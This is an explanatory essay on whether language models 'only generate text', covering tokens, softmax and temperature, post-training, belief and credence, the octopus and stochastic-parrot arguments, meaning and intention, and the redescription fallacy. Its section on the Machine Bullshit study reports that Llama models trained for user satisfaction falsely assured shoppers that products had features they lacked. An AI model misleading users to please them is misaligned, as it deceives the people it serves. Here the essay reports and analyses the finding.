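# Do Language Models Only Generate Text? What the Description Implies for Their Knowledge and Bias

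## How a language model produces text, and four meanings of "only"

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates how it will continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, write code and get advice. The program is a neural network, which is trained rather than programmed with hand-written rules. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network performs its task well. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters.

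Attempts to approximate language statistically are much older than these products. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) traces them to a 1948 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who built rough approximations to English and wrote that the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

Because the models work this way, people often say that they only generate likely text, and so have no knowledge, beliefs or opinions of their own. This is the text-only view. Most of the argument depends on the inference from the first claim to the second. Judging that inference requires knowing what a model does at each step of producing text, since "only" can apply to more than one step.

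### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes in tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and the model handles each one as a number. A model may receive the word "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that the well-known failure of models to count the r's in that word is closer to a limit of perception than of thought.

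Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the path from tokens to probabilities. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. A stack of layers then revises each vector in the light of the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, this revision links "it" to "class". At the end the network computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative, and a higher logit means a likelier token. The softmax formula converts them into probabilities:

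$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called temperature, which is 1 for now. Taking the exponential makes every value positive and preserves the order of the scores, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the input is "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, the vocabulary has three tokens. Canberra has a logit of 3.0, Sydney 2.0 and Melbourne 0.5. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39 and 1.65, which add up to about 29.12. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06.

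Next-token prediction is the training task of assigning such probabilities to the token that comes next in a text. The text supplies both the inputs and the answers, as Sebastian Raschka's *next token prediction* explains, so nobody has to label anything. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" yields a series of exercises: "The" should lead to "capital", "The capital" to "of", and so on up to the last word. The cross-entropy loss scores each attempt:

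$$L = -\ln p(\text{the token that actually follows})$$

If Canberra follows, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. A probability of 1 for Canberra would have given a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.06 a loss of nearly 3. An algorithm then works out how each parameter contributed to the loss and shifts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. In the example, the push on each logit is proportional to the gap between the probability and the right answer, which is 0.31 upwards for Canberra, 0.25 downwards for Sydney and 0.06 downwards for Melbourne. Training repeats this across text that can total trillions of words.

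The loss measures how well the prediction fits the text, not whether the text is true of Australia. Had the training sentence ended in "Sydney", the same prediction would have had a loss of 1.37, and the update would have raised the probability of "Sydney". This is a fair point for the text-only view. But the texts are mostly about something, and a model may have to learn facts to predict them. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the examples "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", where a good prediction of the next word is also a correct answer.

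### Sampling and temperature

To turn these probabilities into text, the system picks one token at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the input, and runs the model again on the longer input to pick the next. This process is called sampling. With the probabilities above, about one run in four would produce "Sydney", although the model gives Canberra the highest probability every time.

The user, or the company that runs the service, can alter the lottery. Temperature divides all the logits before the softmax step. Values below 1 widen the differences between tokens and make the output more predictable; values above 1 flatten them. At a temperature of 0, by convention, the system always takes the likeliest token. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution as it is, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. A further device, top-*p* sampling, keeps the smallest set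 of likely tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold and discards the rest. The same three logits then give quite different odds:

| Setting | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Temperature 1, top-*p* at 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

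### Base models and post-training

A model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model. It continues text, which makes it awkward to talk to. The *LLM literacy series* gives two versions of one small model, Ministral-3-8B, the same message from someone who feels overwhelmed at work and asks what to do. The base version continues the message as a piece of text, because nothing marks it as one side of a conversation. The other version, which has had further training, behaves like an assistant.

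Post-training is the name for all such later training. It usually begins with example dialogues, in which developers show the model instructions together with suitable responses. At this stage the task is still prediction, on texts that the developers have chosen. Then the method changes. In reinforcement learning the model generates a whole response, something scores that response, and the training procedure makes similar responses more or less likely. The score can come from a second model that has learned from human ratings which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming it can come from a rule, such as a comparison with the known solution or a test that the code must pass; *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) draws the distinction in these terms. For the rule-based kind, *DéjàQ* (2026) states the quantity that training maximises:

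$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The model $\pi_\theta$ generates an answer $y$ to a problem $x$. The reward $r$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference version of the model. Training adjusts the model to maximize the average of reward minus penalty.

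This formula doesn't include a token that "actually follows", because the model is producing new text and has no existing text to match. Suppose the model generates eight solutions to a problem and two are right. If a right solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.25, so the right solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The most common method then gives every token in a solution the same credit or penalty. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this is crude, since the word "Let" in a 3,000-token derivation gets as much credit as the step that decides the argument.

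The model still puts out one token at a time, and the softmax formula still applies, but the probabilities have a different meaning. In a base model, a probability of 0.69 estimates how often a token follows such a context in the training texts. After reinforcement learning, it also reflects which tokens have led to rewarded answers, and it need not estimate the frequency of anything. Boris the Brave's blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* concludes that by the end of this stage it makes little sense to speak of predicting any specific token. In a comment under the post, a reader replies that people who use the phrase mean that many of the models' weaknesses, such as skills that depend heavily on the available data, come from the large part prediction plays in their development, and that they are not denying that reinforcement learning exists.

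The reader may be right about the weaknesses, but the later stage also helps models learn tasks that are hard to learn through prediction alone. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* examines tasks such as telling whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Learning such a task through prediction alone can require extreme amounts of data or computation. Adding reinforcement learning makes it learnable, as long as long worked demonstrations are not vanishingly rare in the training data. The proof covers a simplified linear model, but the paper also finds the same pattern in Llama models on mathematical problems.

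### Belief, credence and the output probability

A belief is a state of taking something to be true, though philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Knowledge, in the strict sense, also requires that the belief be true and that the person not have reached it by luck. Computer scientists often use "knowledge" more loosely, for any information that a model has absorbed and can use. In that sense, Jurafsky and Martin's claim that models learn knowledge from text is uncontroversial. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is fairly sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia might have a credence of 0.9 that it is.

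The table above gives one reason for caution about reading the model's 0.69 as a credence of this kind. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises Canberra from 0.69 to 0.88 without changing the model's weights or anything it has learned about Australia. If a credence belongs to the model, an outsider should not be able to alter it by changing the temperature. Keeling and Street, who make this argument, acknowledge a possible reply. A temperature of 1 is not arbitrary, since it is typically the value used during training, so one could read off credences only at that temperature and only from the full distribution.

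Even with the dial fixed, the output probability depends on the wording of the input. Suppose the text before the blank is: "Tom, who mixed up every capital he had ever learned, said firmly that the capital of Australia is". A good predictor should now move probability from Canberra to Sydney, because such a story tends to continue with a mistake. As Jurafsky and Martin stress, a prompt changes the context and the activity inside the network, but not the parameters. The new probability describes Tom's next word. This shows that the output probability is different from the model's credence about Canberra, if it has one. It does not show that the model has no such credence, any more than an actor's lines show that the actor has no opinions.

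Output probabilities also differ from credences because they apply to tokens, while credences apply to propositions, the things that sentences state. Keeling and Street try several ways of deriving credences from output probabilities and find that each fails. One is to ask "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and take the probability of "Yes" as the credence, but "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the same thing. The probabilities of these answers could be added up, but some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens, so the totals for yes and no do not sum to 1. Dividing by the combined total for yes and no fixes that but leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question. Finally, rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different numbers, even though the meaning is the same.

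Output probabilities can still be evidence of a model's beliefs, just as a thermometer reading can be evidence of a fever. Another way to measure a belief is to ask the model to state a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that in capable models this answer is a good summary of the belief inferred from their other responses. Whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right is a separate question. For the text-only view, this means that the steadiness of a model's output probabilities does not prove either that it has beliefs or that it lacks them.

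### Four claims in one word

When someone says that a language model "only" generates text, the sentence can carry any of four claims:

- The output claim: what the model produces is text.
- The training claim: the task that shaped the model was predicting text.
- The process claim: what happens inside the model is nothing more than word statistics.
- The belief claim: there is no belief behind the words.

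People tend to offer the output, training and process claims as grounds for the belief claim. Each of them needs help to get there.

The output claim is roughly true, but it proves very little by itself. Grzankowski and colleagues recall the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of someone who writes to a pen-pal for a lifetime without ever meeting them. The letters alone would be ample reason to think that the pen-pal has a mind. To conclude that a language model believes nothing because it only writes, one must also assume that belief requires something besides writing, perhaps a body or senses. Some philosophers do think so, but their argument then depends on their theory of belief rather than on the observation that the model only produces text.

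The claim that language models are only trained to predict the next token is true of base models but incomplete for the assistants that most people use. Even for a base model, it describes the task and not how the network performs it. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a next-token problem, but it is also a logic problem. To conclude from the training claim that a model has no beliefs, one must also assume that training on prediction cannot produce beliefs as a means of predicting well. Millière and Buckner call the inference without such a premise the redescription fallacy. More careful versions of the argument do supply a premise. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), for instance, combines facts about training and processing with an account of what it takes to have implicit beliefs about the meanings of words. Such an argument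 may succeed, but its account of belief needs its own defense.

Read broadly, the process claim is that every step inside the model is arithmetic on numbers that came from text. That is correct, but a brain is also a collection of cells exchanging signals, and few people conclude from this that nobody believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a low-level explanation rules out belief only if it meets two conditions. It must be incompatible with the explanation in terms of belief, and it must be the better of the two. They doubt that "it is predicting the next token" often meets either condition. The phrase applies equally well to a right answer, a wrong answer and gibberish, so it doesn't help predict which the model will produce. They grant that such explanations sometimes meet both conditions. For example, models produce reports of conscious experience, and their training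 on countless human reports of experience plausibly explains this in full.

On a narrower reading, the process claim is that the network tracks only which words go with which other words, not the things that words describe. This is a serious hypothesis, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. Even if true, it would rule out belief only if belief requires an inner state that represents the world. Many philosophers think it does, but interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever goes on inside.

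Language models may well have no beliefs, even though the argument from the word "only" is missing a premise. Anyone who makes that argument still needs to explain what belief is and give a reason to think that the models lack it.

If models have no beliefs, then on the usual philosophical definition they have no knowledge either, however much accurate information they give out. They can still be biased, because bias here means a systematic tilt in outputs, either towards one political side or for or against a group of people. Jurafsky and Martin's list of things a model can learn from prediction ends with the example "The professor said that he". A model trained on enough sentences like this may come to associate professors with men. If such a model ranks an applicant lower as a result, the applicant is equally disadvantaged whether or not the model has beliefs.

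## The case that language models only generate text

The argument from the word "only" is missing a premise, and the linguists and philosophers who have defended the text-only view most carefully try to supply one. Some argue that nobody can learn meaning from text alone. Others argue that words mean something only when a speaker intends something by them, or that a system built to sound plausible has no concern for truth. Most of these arguments would still apply to a model that answered every question correctly.

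### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known version of this argument in 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They separate form from meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the link between a form and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

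In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at statistics, and after listening long enough it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

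This works for small talk. Later, A invents a coconut catapult, sends the instructions and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can send the kind of praise that B used to send, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help defending herself, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

The argument behind the story has four premises:

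- Meaning links words to things and purposes outside language.
- The octopus receives only the words.
- Nobody can work out the link from the words alone, however clever they are and however much text they have.
- A language model trained on text is in the octopus's position.

It follows that the model doesn't learn meaning. The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody can recover the link from words alone, which the story supports in two ways. The bear is supposed to show that the octopus will eventually give itself away, and the coconut catapult that even when the octopus succeeds, A is the one who makes sense of the message.

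The bear example is now less convincing. Current models are trained on vastly more text than two islanders' telegrams, including plenty about bears, and can give sensible advice to someone armed with sticks. They also don't simply look up stored replies. Millière and Buckner point to evidence that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They also describe a more careful sceptical view, that models do well only on tasks close to their training examples, and acknowledge that a superficial change of wording can still make performance collapse.

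The coconut example is harder to dismiss, because better answers don't count against it. If A does all the interpreting, the octopus would know no more about bears than before, even if its advice about the bear were flawless. But this argument needs a separate reason to think that relations among words carry too little information about the things they describe. Experiments on what models represent internally can partly settle whether that is true.

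The argument also covers only training on form. When developers reward a model for code that passes a test, the reward depends on what happened when the program ran, which is a fact outside the text. This weakens the comparison with the octopus for programming, but not for physical objects such as coconuts.

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to real systems such as GPT-3 and gave the view its slogan, "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine and "without any reference to meaning".

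If language models only generate text, something has to explain why the text reads as though somebody meant it. On the paper's account, the reader supplies the coherence. People in conversation rely on shared background knowledge and keep track of what the other person believes and intends. Readers do much the same with a stranger's text, building a partial picture of the writer as they go, and they still do this when the writer is a machine. As an example, the paper reprints a GPT-3 text about a Russian mercenary group that describes its leader's career at length, with dates and postings.

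This explains why people would find meaning in a model's output even if there were none, but it doesn't show that there is none, because readers interpret human writing in the same way. Bender and colleagues base that claim on the argument about form and on experiments in which models had passed tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. The experiments were a fair criticism of the systems of the time, but they don't show that all later models pass such tests in the same way.

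Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects to a simpler argument, that a system trained to predict missing words must be insensitive to their meanings. The vectors this training produces have represented word meaning well in many other tasks, such as translation and working out which noun a pronoun refers to. He takes this as partial support for the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the pattern of a word's occurrences across texts can represent its meaning. A defender of the parrot comparison could reply that a representation can be good enough for engineers' purposes without meaning anything to the model. The philosophical arguments below address this reply.

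Bender has since made her case to general readers in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. The book attacks the hype around AI and describes chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text.

### What the parrot picks up from the web

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that a model repeating patterns from web text will repeat the dominant views in it, including prejudices against people with less power. People who say that a model only generates text sometimes mean that it can't be biased, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's argument.

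According to this argument, some groups are overrepresented among the people who write the training text. Internet users are younger than the population as a whole and more often live in rich countries. The developers of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Harassment also drives some people off the large sites, and crawlers are less likely to find the blogs where they write instead, because those blogs attract fewer links.

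Filtering narrows the selection further. For GPT-3, developers kept the web pages that most resembled GPT-2's data. For another large training set, they threw out every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. That removes pornography, but also pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Because retraining is expensive, a model can keep repeating older ways of talking after a social movement has changed them. Bender and colleagues call this risk value-lock.

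The paper concludes that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the English training data than in the population. The surveys alone can't establish this, because they count writers, not opinions. The paper cites more direct evidence from an analysis of GPT-2's training data, which found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. There is also evidence from models such as BERT, a 2018 Google model that linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words.

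Some bias in generated text is subtle, such as the phrase "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men, or the word "tantrum" for a woman's account of sexism. People who read such text may come to share the stereotype, and later models may be trained on the text.

A model can produce biased text without holding a view, if its training text is skewed and training passes the skew on. The second condition is more complicated now than in 2021, because post-training can weaken a skew in the web text or introduce a different one. The paper gives good reason to expect some bias in a base model, but it can't show which way a current assistant leans.

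### Meaning and the speaker's intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye give a different argument for the text-only view. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, which language models can't have. They conclude that the models' outputs have no literal meaning.

The case for the claim about intentions begins with ambiguity. Sita sees a sports bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they would naturally take her sentence in the sense that makes it true. Yet most people would judge that she said something false, which suggests that what she said depends on what she had in mind.

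Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds have no inherent meaning, and the same string could belong to endless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and which one Sita is speaking depends on her intention. The intention can be entirely implicit. She only needs to have a concept corresponding to the word and to speak because of a thought containing that concept, which small children can do.

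The claim that models can't do the same rests on several observations, some stronger than others. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever bat is meant. This is true only of a token's initial vector, before the network's layers revise it. Grindrod makes the point with "bank", which older systems represented by one fixed vector for both rivers and finance. The transformer, the design behind current models, largely removed this defect. The model may still lack the information to distinguish the two meanings of "bat" if the sentence has no surrounding context.

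A language model also samples its tokens at random and can give inconsistent answers to the same question. When Sita gives directions, her wording may vary, but every version expresses the same belief about the subway. This contrast between Sita and the model holds when the model's answers differ in content, but not when ten samples recommend the same train in different words.

The philosophers also argue that models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish", so any implicit beliefs the models have would be about correlations between tokens. They overlook training by reward. Even for a base model, using the training task to infer what the model learned is another case of the redescription fallacy.

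A deeper difficulty is that nothing in the network marks its numbers as standing for words. Engineers have trained the same kind of network on images, brain scans and proteins, and a set of vectors by itself fits many interpretations. This argument doesn't depend on any detail that better engineering might change. But nerve cells also receive unlabeled signals, so something other than labels must determine what a brain's states represent. The question is whether the same thing can determine what a model's states represent.

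### Borrowed words and the role of a concept

A word's history is one candidate for what lets a speaker use it to refer to something. Philosophers known as externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this view to language models in 2024, with an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Her only belief about him is now false, because Gödel proved it. Yet when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, the Italian mathematician. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who used it for him.

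On this view, the octopus argument rests on a wrong description of the text a model learns from. That text consists of words that people used to refer to things, and a model that picks up "Peano" from it can refer to Peano without having met him, just as Lucy can.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a point from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who argued that to borrow a word's reference from others, a speaker must intend to use the word as they do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection. They say the required intention must be very slight, something like a general intention to take part in a language community, and that they know of no clear argument that a model can or can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that such a general intention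 wouldn't settle which kind of bat a speaker means.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop the intention. They hold that a name used by a system can refer to whatever was the main cause of the information the system received under that name. This is a problem for names that many people share. If a boxer is the main cause of the information a model received under the name "Muhammad", then a message telling some other Muhammad his credit score would seem to be about the boxer. A version that took account of context might avoid this result, but it would need an explanation of how context selects the right cause.

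Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer another thought experiment that bears on causal history. They imagine a community whose texts are statistically identical to English ones, although the words mean very different things. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as a model trained on English, so the meanings seem to make no difference to it. An externalist can accept this and still say that the two models' words refer to different things, because the words come from different communities. The example shows that a model's weights don't determine what its words refer to, but externalists never claimed that they do.

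Another reply is that meaning can come from inside the system. In conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, and Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a model can capture such roles from the relations between tokens. The word "and" is the easiest case. Anyone who accepts both "A" and "B" may infer "A and B", and anyone who accepts "A and B" may infer each part. If a model uses "and" according to these rules, then on this theory the word means the same for the model as it does for people.

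The reply is that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern. A circuit called an AND gate gives a high output only when both inputs are high, and nobody thinks its output is about conjunction. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the pattern counts as "and" only when A and B already stand for things that can be true or false. That is a good reason to doubt that a single word's role alone is enough to give it meaning. The objection works less clearly against a very large network of roles, in which "coconut" connects to trees, ropes and weight, and these connect to thousands of other concepts. The question there is whether such a network can represent the world without any other contact with it.

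Grindrod argues that a newcomer's words can draw their meaning from language itself, a system that existed before any of its present users. A language model's output could then be meaningful even if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions. If he is right, the claim that the outputs are meaningless is false, but there may still be no belief behind them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the outputs can still be useful. They think users read a chatbot's output the way a passer-by can read a sentence that an ant happened to trace in the sand, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, the user takes "bat" to mean the animal and may learn something true.

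### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. Liars care what the truth is because they are trying to hide it, but a student who talks about a book without having read it doesn't care whether what they say is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, even when it is true.

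They prefer it to "hallucination", the usual term for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. To hallucinate is to misperceive the world, so the term suggests that connecting the model to better sources would fix the problem. But they argue that a model connected to a database will use the contents to make its text more convincing, and can still send the wrong query or misreport the result.

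"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. The paper confidently argues that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, but says the hard kind depends on whether a model can have intentions.

The soft definition of bullshit is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A railway timetable has no concern for truth either, but nobody calls it bullshit, presumably because its makers were trying to get the times right. The charge against ChatGPT must therefore concern what its developers trained it to do. The charge is reasonable if they trained it only to produce convincing text, but weaker where they rewarded correct answers, as they do in mathematics and programming.

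Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this indifference. Their Bullshit Index compares a model's claims with its supposed beliefs:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to a statement, $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between them. Suppose a model assigns four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it asserts the two most likely statements and denies the others, the correlation is about 0.99 and the index about 0.01. If it asserts the most and least likely statements and denies the two in between, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always denied the statements it rated likely and asserted those it rated unlikely would have a correlation close to −1 and so a low index as well, which fits Frankfurt's point that liars keep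 track of the truth.

The main experiment used an imaginary online shop. A customer asks for a product with some feature, and the assistant has private information about the cheapest of three products: it has the feature, it lacks it, or the listing doesn't say. The researchers built 3,600 such scenarios and tested small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified what the assistant told the customer. For Llama-3-8b the results, in per cent, were:

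| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the feature: before | Claimed the feature: after | Denied the feature: before | Denied the feature: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5 | 97.8 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Listing doesn't say | 20.9 | 84.5 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Product lacks it | 11.8 | 67.9 | 61.9 | 25.8 |

In the remaining cases the assistant expressed uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall association between the information and the claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about it.

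The large increase in false assurances doesn't depend on any theory of belief, but the conclusion about commitment does. The index defines "belief" as the probability of the first token when the model answers a multiple-choice question, so strictly it compares one kind of output with another. This definition closely resembles the measures that Keeling and Street found inadequate.

A second test used 2,400 scenarios for 100 assistants to check for habits of speech such as empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Human raters hardly agreed on what counted as these habits, which weakens the test. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the automated judge matched the raters in every case where at least 80% of them agreed.

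The shop experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything a language model writes is equally indifferent to truth. Before the extra training, the model's claims followed its information fairly well, and rewarding it for pleasing customers weakened that connection. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that following the information in a prompt isn't the same as caring about truth. But then indifference in their sense no longer predicts how often a model will mislead anyone, which is a large part of why it seemed worrying. The models were also small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants, but the broader finding that the choice of reward can make a large difference still applies.

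### From these arguments to knowledge and bias

The conclusion of the octopus argument is that a model doesn't know what its text is about. This follows only if the link between words and things can't be learned from text and knowing a fact requires that link. Computer scientists who use "knowledge" in the looser sense don't accept that knowing requires the link, so they can accept the whole octopus story and still say that models know things.

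If a model's outputs are meaningless, the model never asserts anything. A user who learns something from a chatbot then isn't taking the chatbot's word for it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how else the learning works. The model could still have beliefs. Most people would say that a dog can believe there is food in the bowl, even though it has never uttered a meaningful sentence. To rule out beliefs as well, the philosophers have to add that a model stores only information about sequences of tokens, which is the narrower reading of the process claim.

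The bullshit thesis implies even less about knowledge, because a bullshitter may know the truth. A salesman who says whatever will sell the car could still have read the inspection report. The thesis does support warning users that a model's fluency is no reason to believe what it says.

Of these works, only the paper on stochastic parrots draws a detailed conclusion about bias, and it concludes that the models are biased. The inference from "it only generates text" to "it can't be biased" depends on the assumption that bias requires an opinion, and none of the arguments above supports that assumption. Showing that the outputs are strictly meaningless wouldn't support the inference either, because an insult can still hurt a reader who understands it only by pretending that someone wrote it.

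Bender and colleagues argue that because synthetic text has no speaker, it can enter a conversation without any person or organization being accountable for it. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's automatic translation turned his Arabic post, "good morning," into "attack them" in Hebrew.

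## The case that the description confuses the training task with what was learned

The academic arguments for the text-only view each add a premise about meaning, intention or truth. Journalists often argue without such a premise, inferring what a model can never do directly from how it works. A widely quoted example is Tyler Austin Harper's essay *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, which The Atlantic published in June 2025.

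Harper objects to the way AI companies describe their products. Sam Altman of OpenAI praises a model's "emotional intelligence", Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants models that understand the world (passage reproduced in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*). Harper thinks all three make a conceptual error. He writes that language models are "impressive probability gadgets" that produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word (quoted in jsr6720's *ai and the man behind the curtain*). The journalist Kelsey Piper, in her 2026 reply *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument), quotes his conclusion that they "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all".

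Piper also thinks Harper believes he has rebutted the claim that AI will transform the world, which seems unfair to the essay. According to the extracts in Briefly's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent*, Harper writes that calling AI a con doesn't mean it "will not transform the world". Piper says Harper has since promoted the essay as an answer to forecasts about jobs. If so, he is claiming more for it than it supports, but the dispute that matters here is about understanding.

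Harper has to justify the words "cannot" and "will not" from how the models work, because failures observed in today's models could not support them, however numerous. His critics attack his inference from how the models work to what they lack.

### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner call this step the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to conclude that because developers first train a model to predict the next token, it only predicts tokens and so can't have a sophisticated ability such as reasoning. They object that this ignores later training, which optimizes the model for things other than prediction, and that it treats the learning objective, the quantity that training improves, as a full description of the resulting system.

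A person can overlook a model's later training without being wrong about what it learned from predicting text, or the reverse. GPT-2's base model had no later training, so someone who says that it "just predicts" hasn't overlooked any, but may still be wrong about what it learned in order to predict.

A training objective doesn't show what a model learned, as an example from outside computing makes clear. Suppose a driving school pays its instructors by the number of pupils who pass the test. The pay rule shapes everything the instructors do, but it doesn't show whether the pupils learned to drive or only learned the examiner's favourite route. Finding out requires testing a pupil on an unfamiliar road. The pay rule is also no evidence that the pupils can drive, so people who argue against Harper can't rely on the training objective either.

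Millière and Buckner accept some arguments from a model's construction. Computer scientists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute, and such proofs supply the premise that the fallacy leaves out. For example, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can't solve some problems that require many sequential steps, however well it is trained. It can solve some of these problems if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. The model gets this additional computation by generating text, so it is odd to say that it "only" generates text.

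For most abilities nobody has such a proof, and Millière and Buckner conclude that researchers have to study the trained model. Some researchers say that abilities such as translation emerge as unintended by-products of prediction. Sceptics answer that the training data often explains these abilities after the fact, and that it isn't very mysterious, for example, if a model that has read thousands of chess games can suggest plausible moves. That is a good reason not to be amazed by an ability, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it.

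### Levels of optimization

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives the best-known explanation of why a model's training objective differs from what the model learns. He argues that the view that models only generate text confuses levels of optimization, and that people are predictors on the same levels as models are.

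On his account, evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs, such as the words of their native language or their mother's face, so evolution supplied ways of learning instead. He takes the most powerful of these to be predictive coding. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next and adjusts its connections towards whatever would have predicted it better. Someone who meets a tiger predicts best by knowing that tigers pounce, so the process builds up knowledge about tigers. Alexander then sets out the corresponding levels for AI:

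| Level | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimization | Evolution, for survival and reproduction | Companies, for profit |
| Learning process | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
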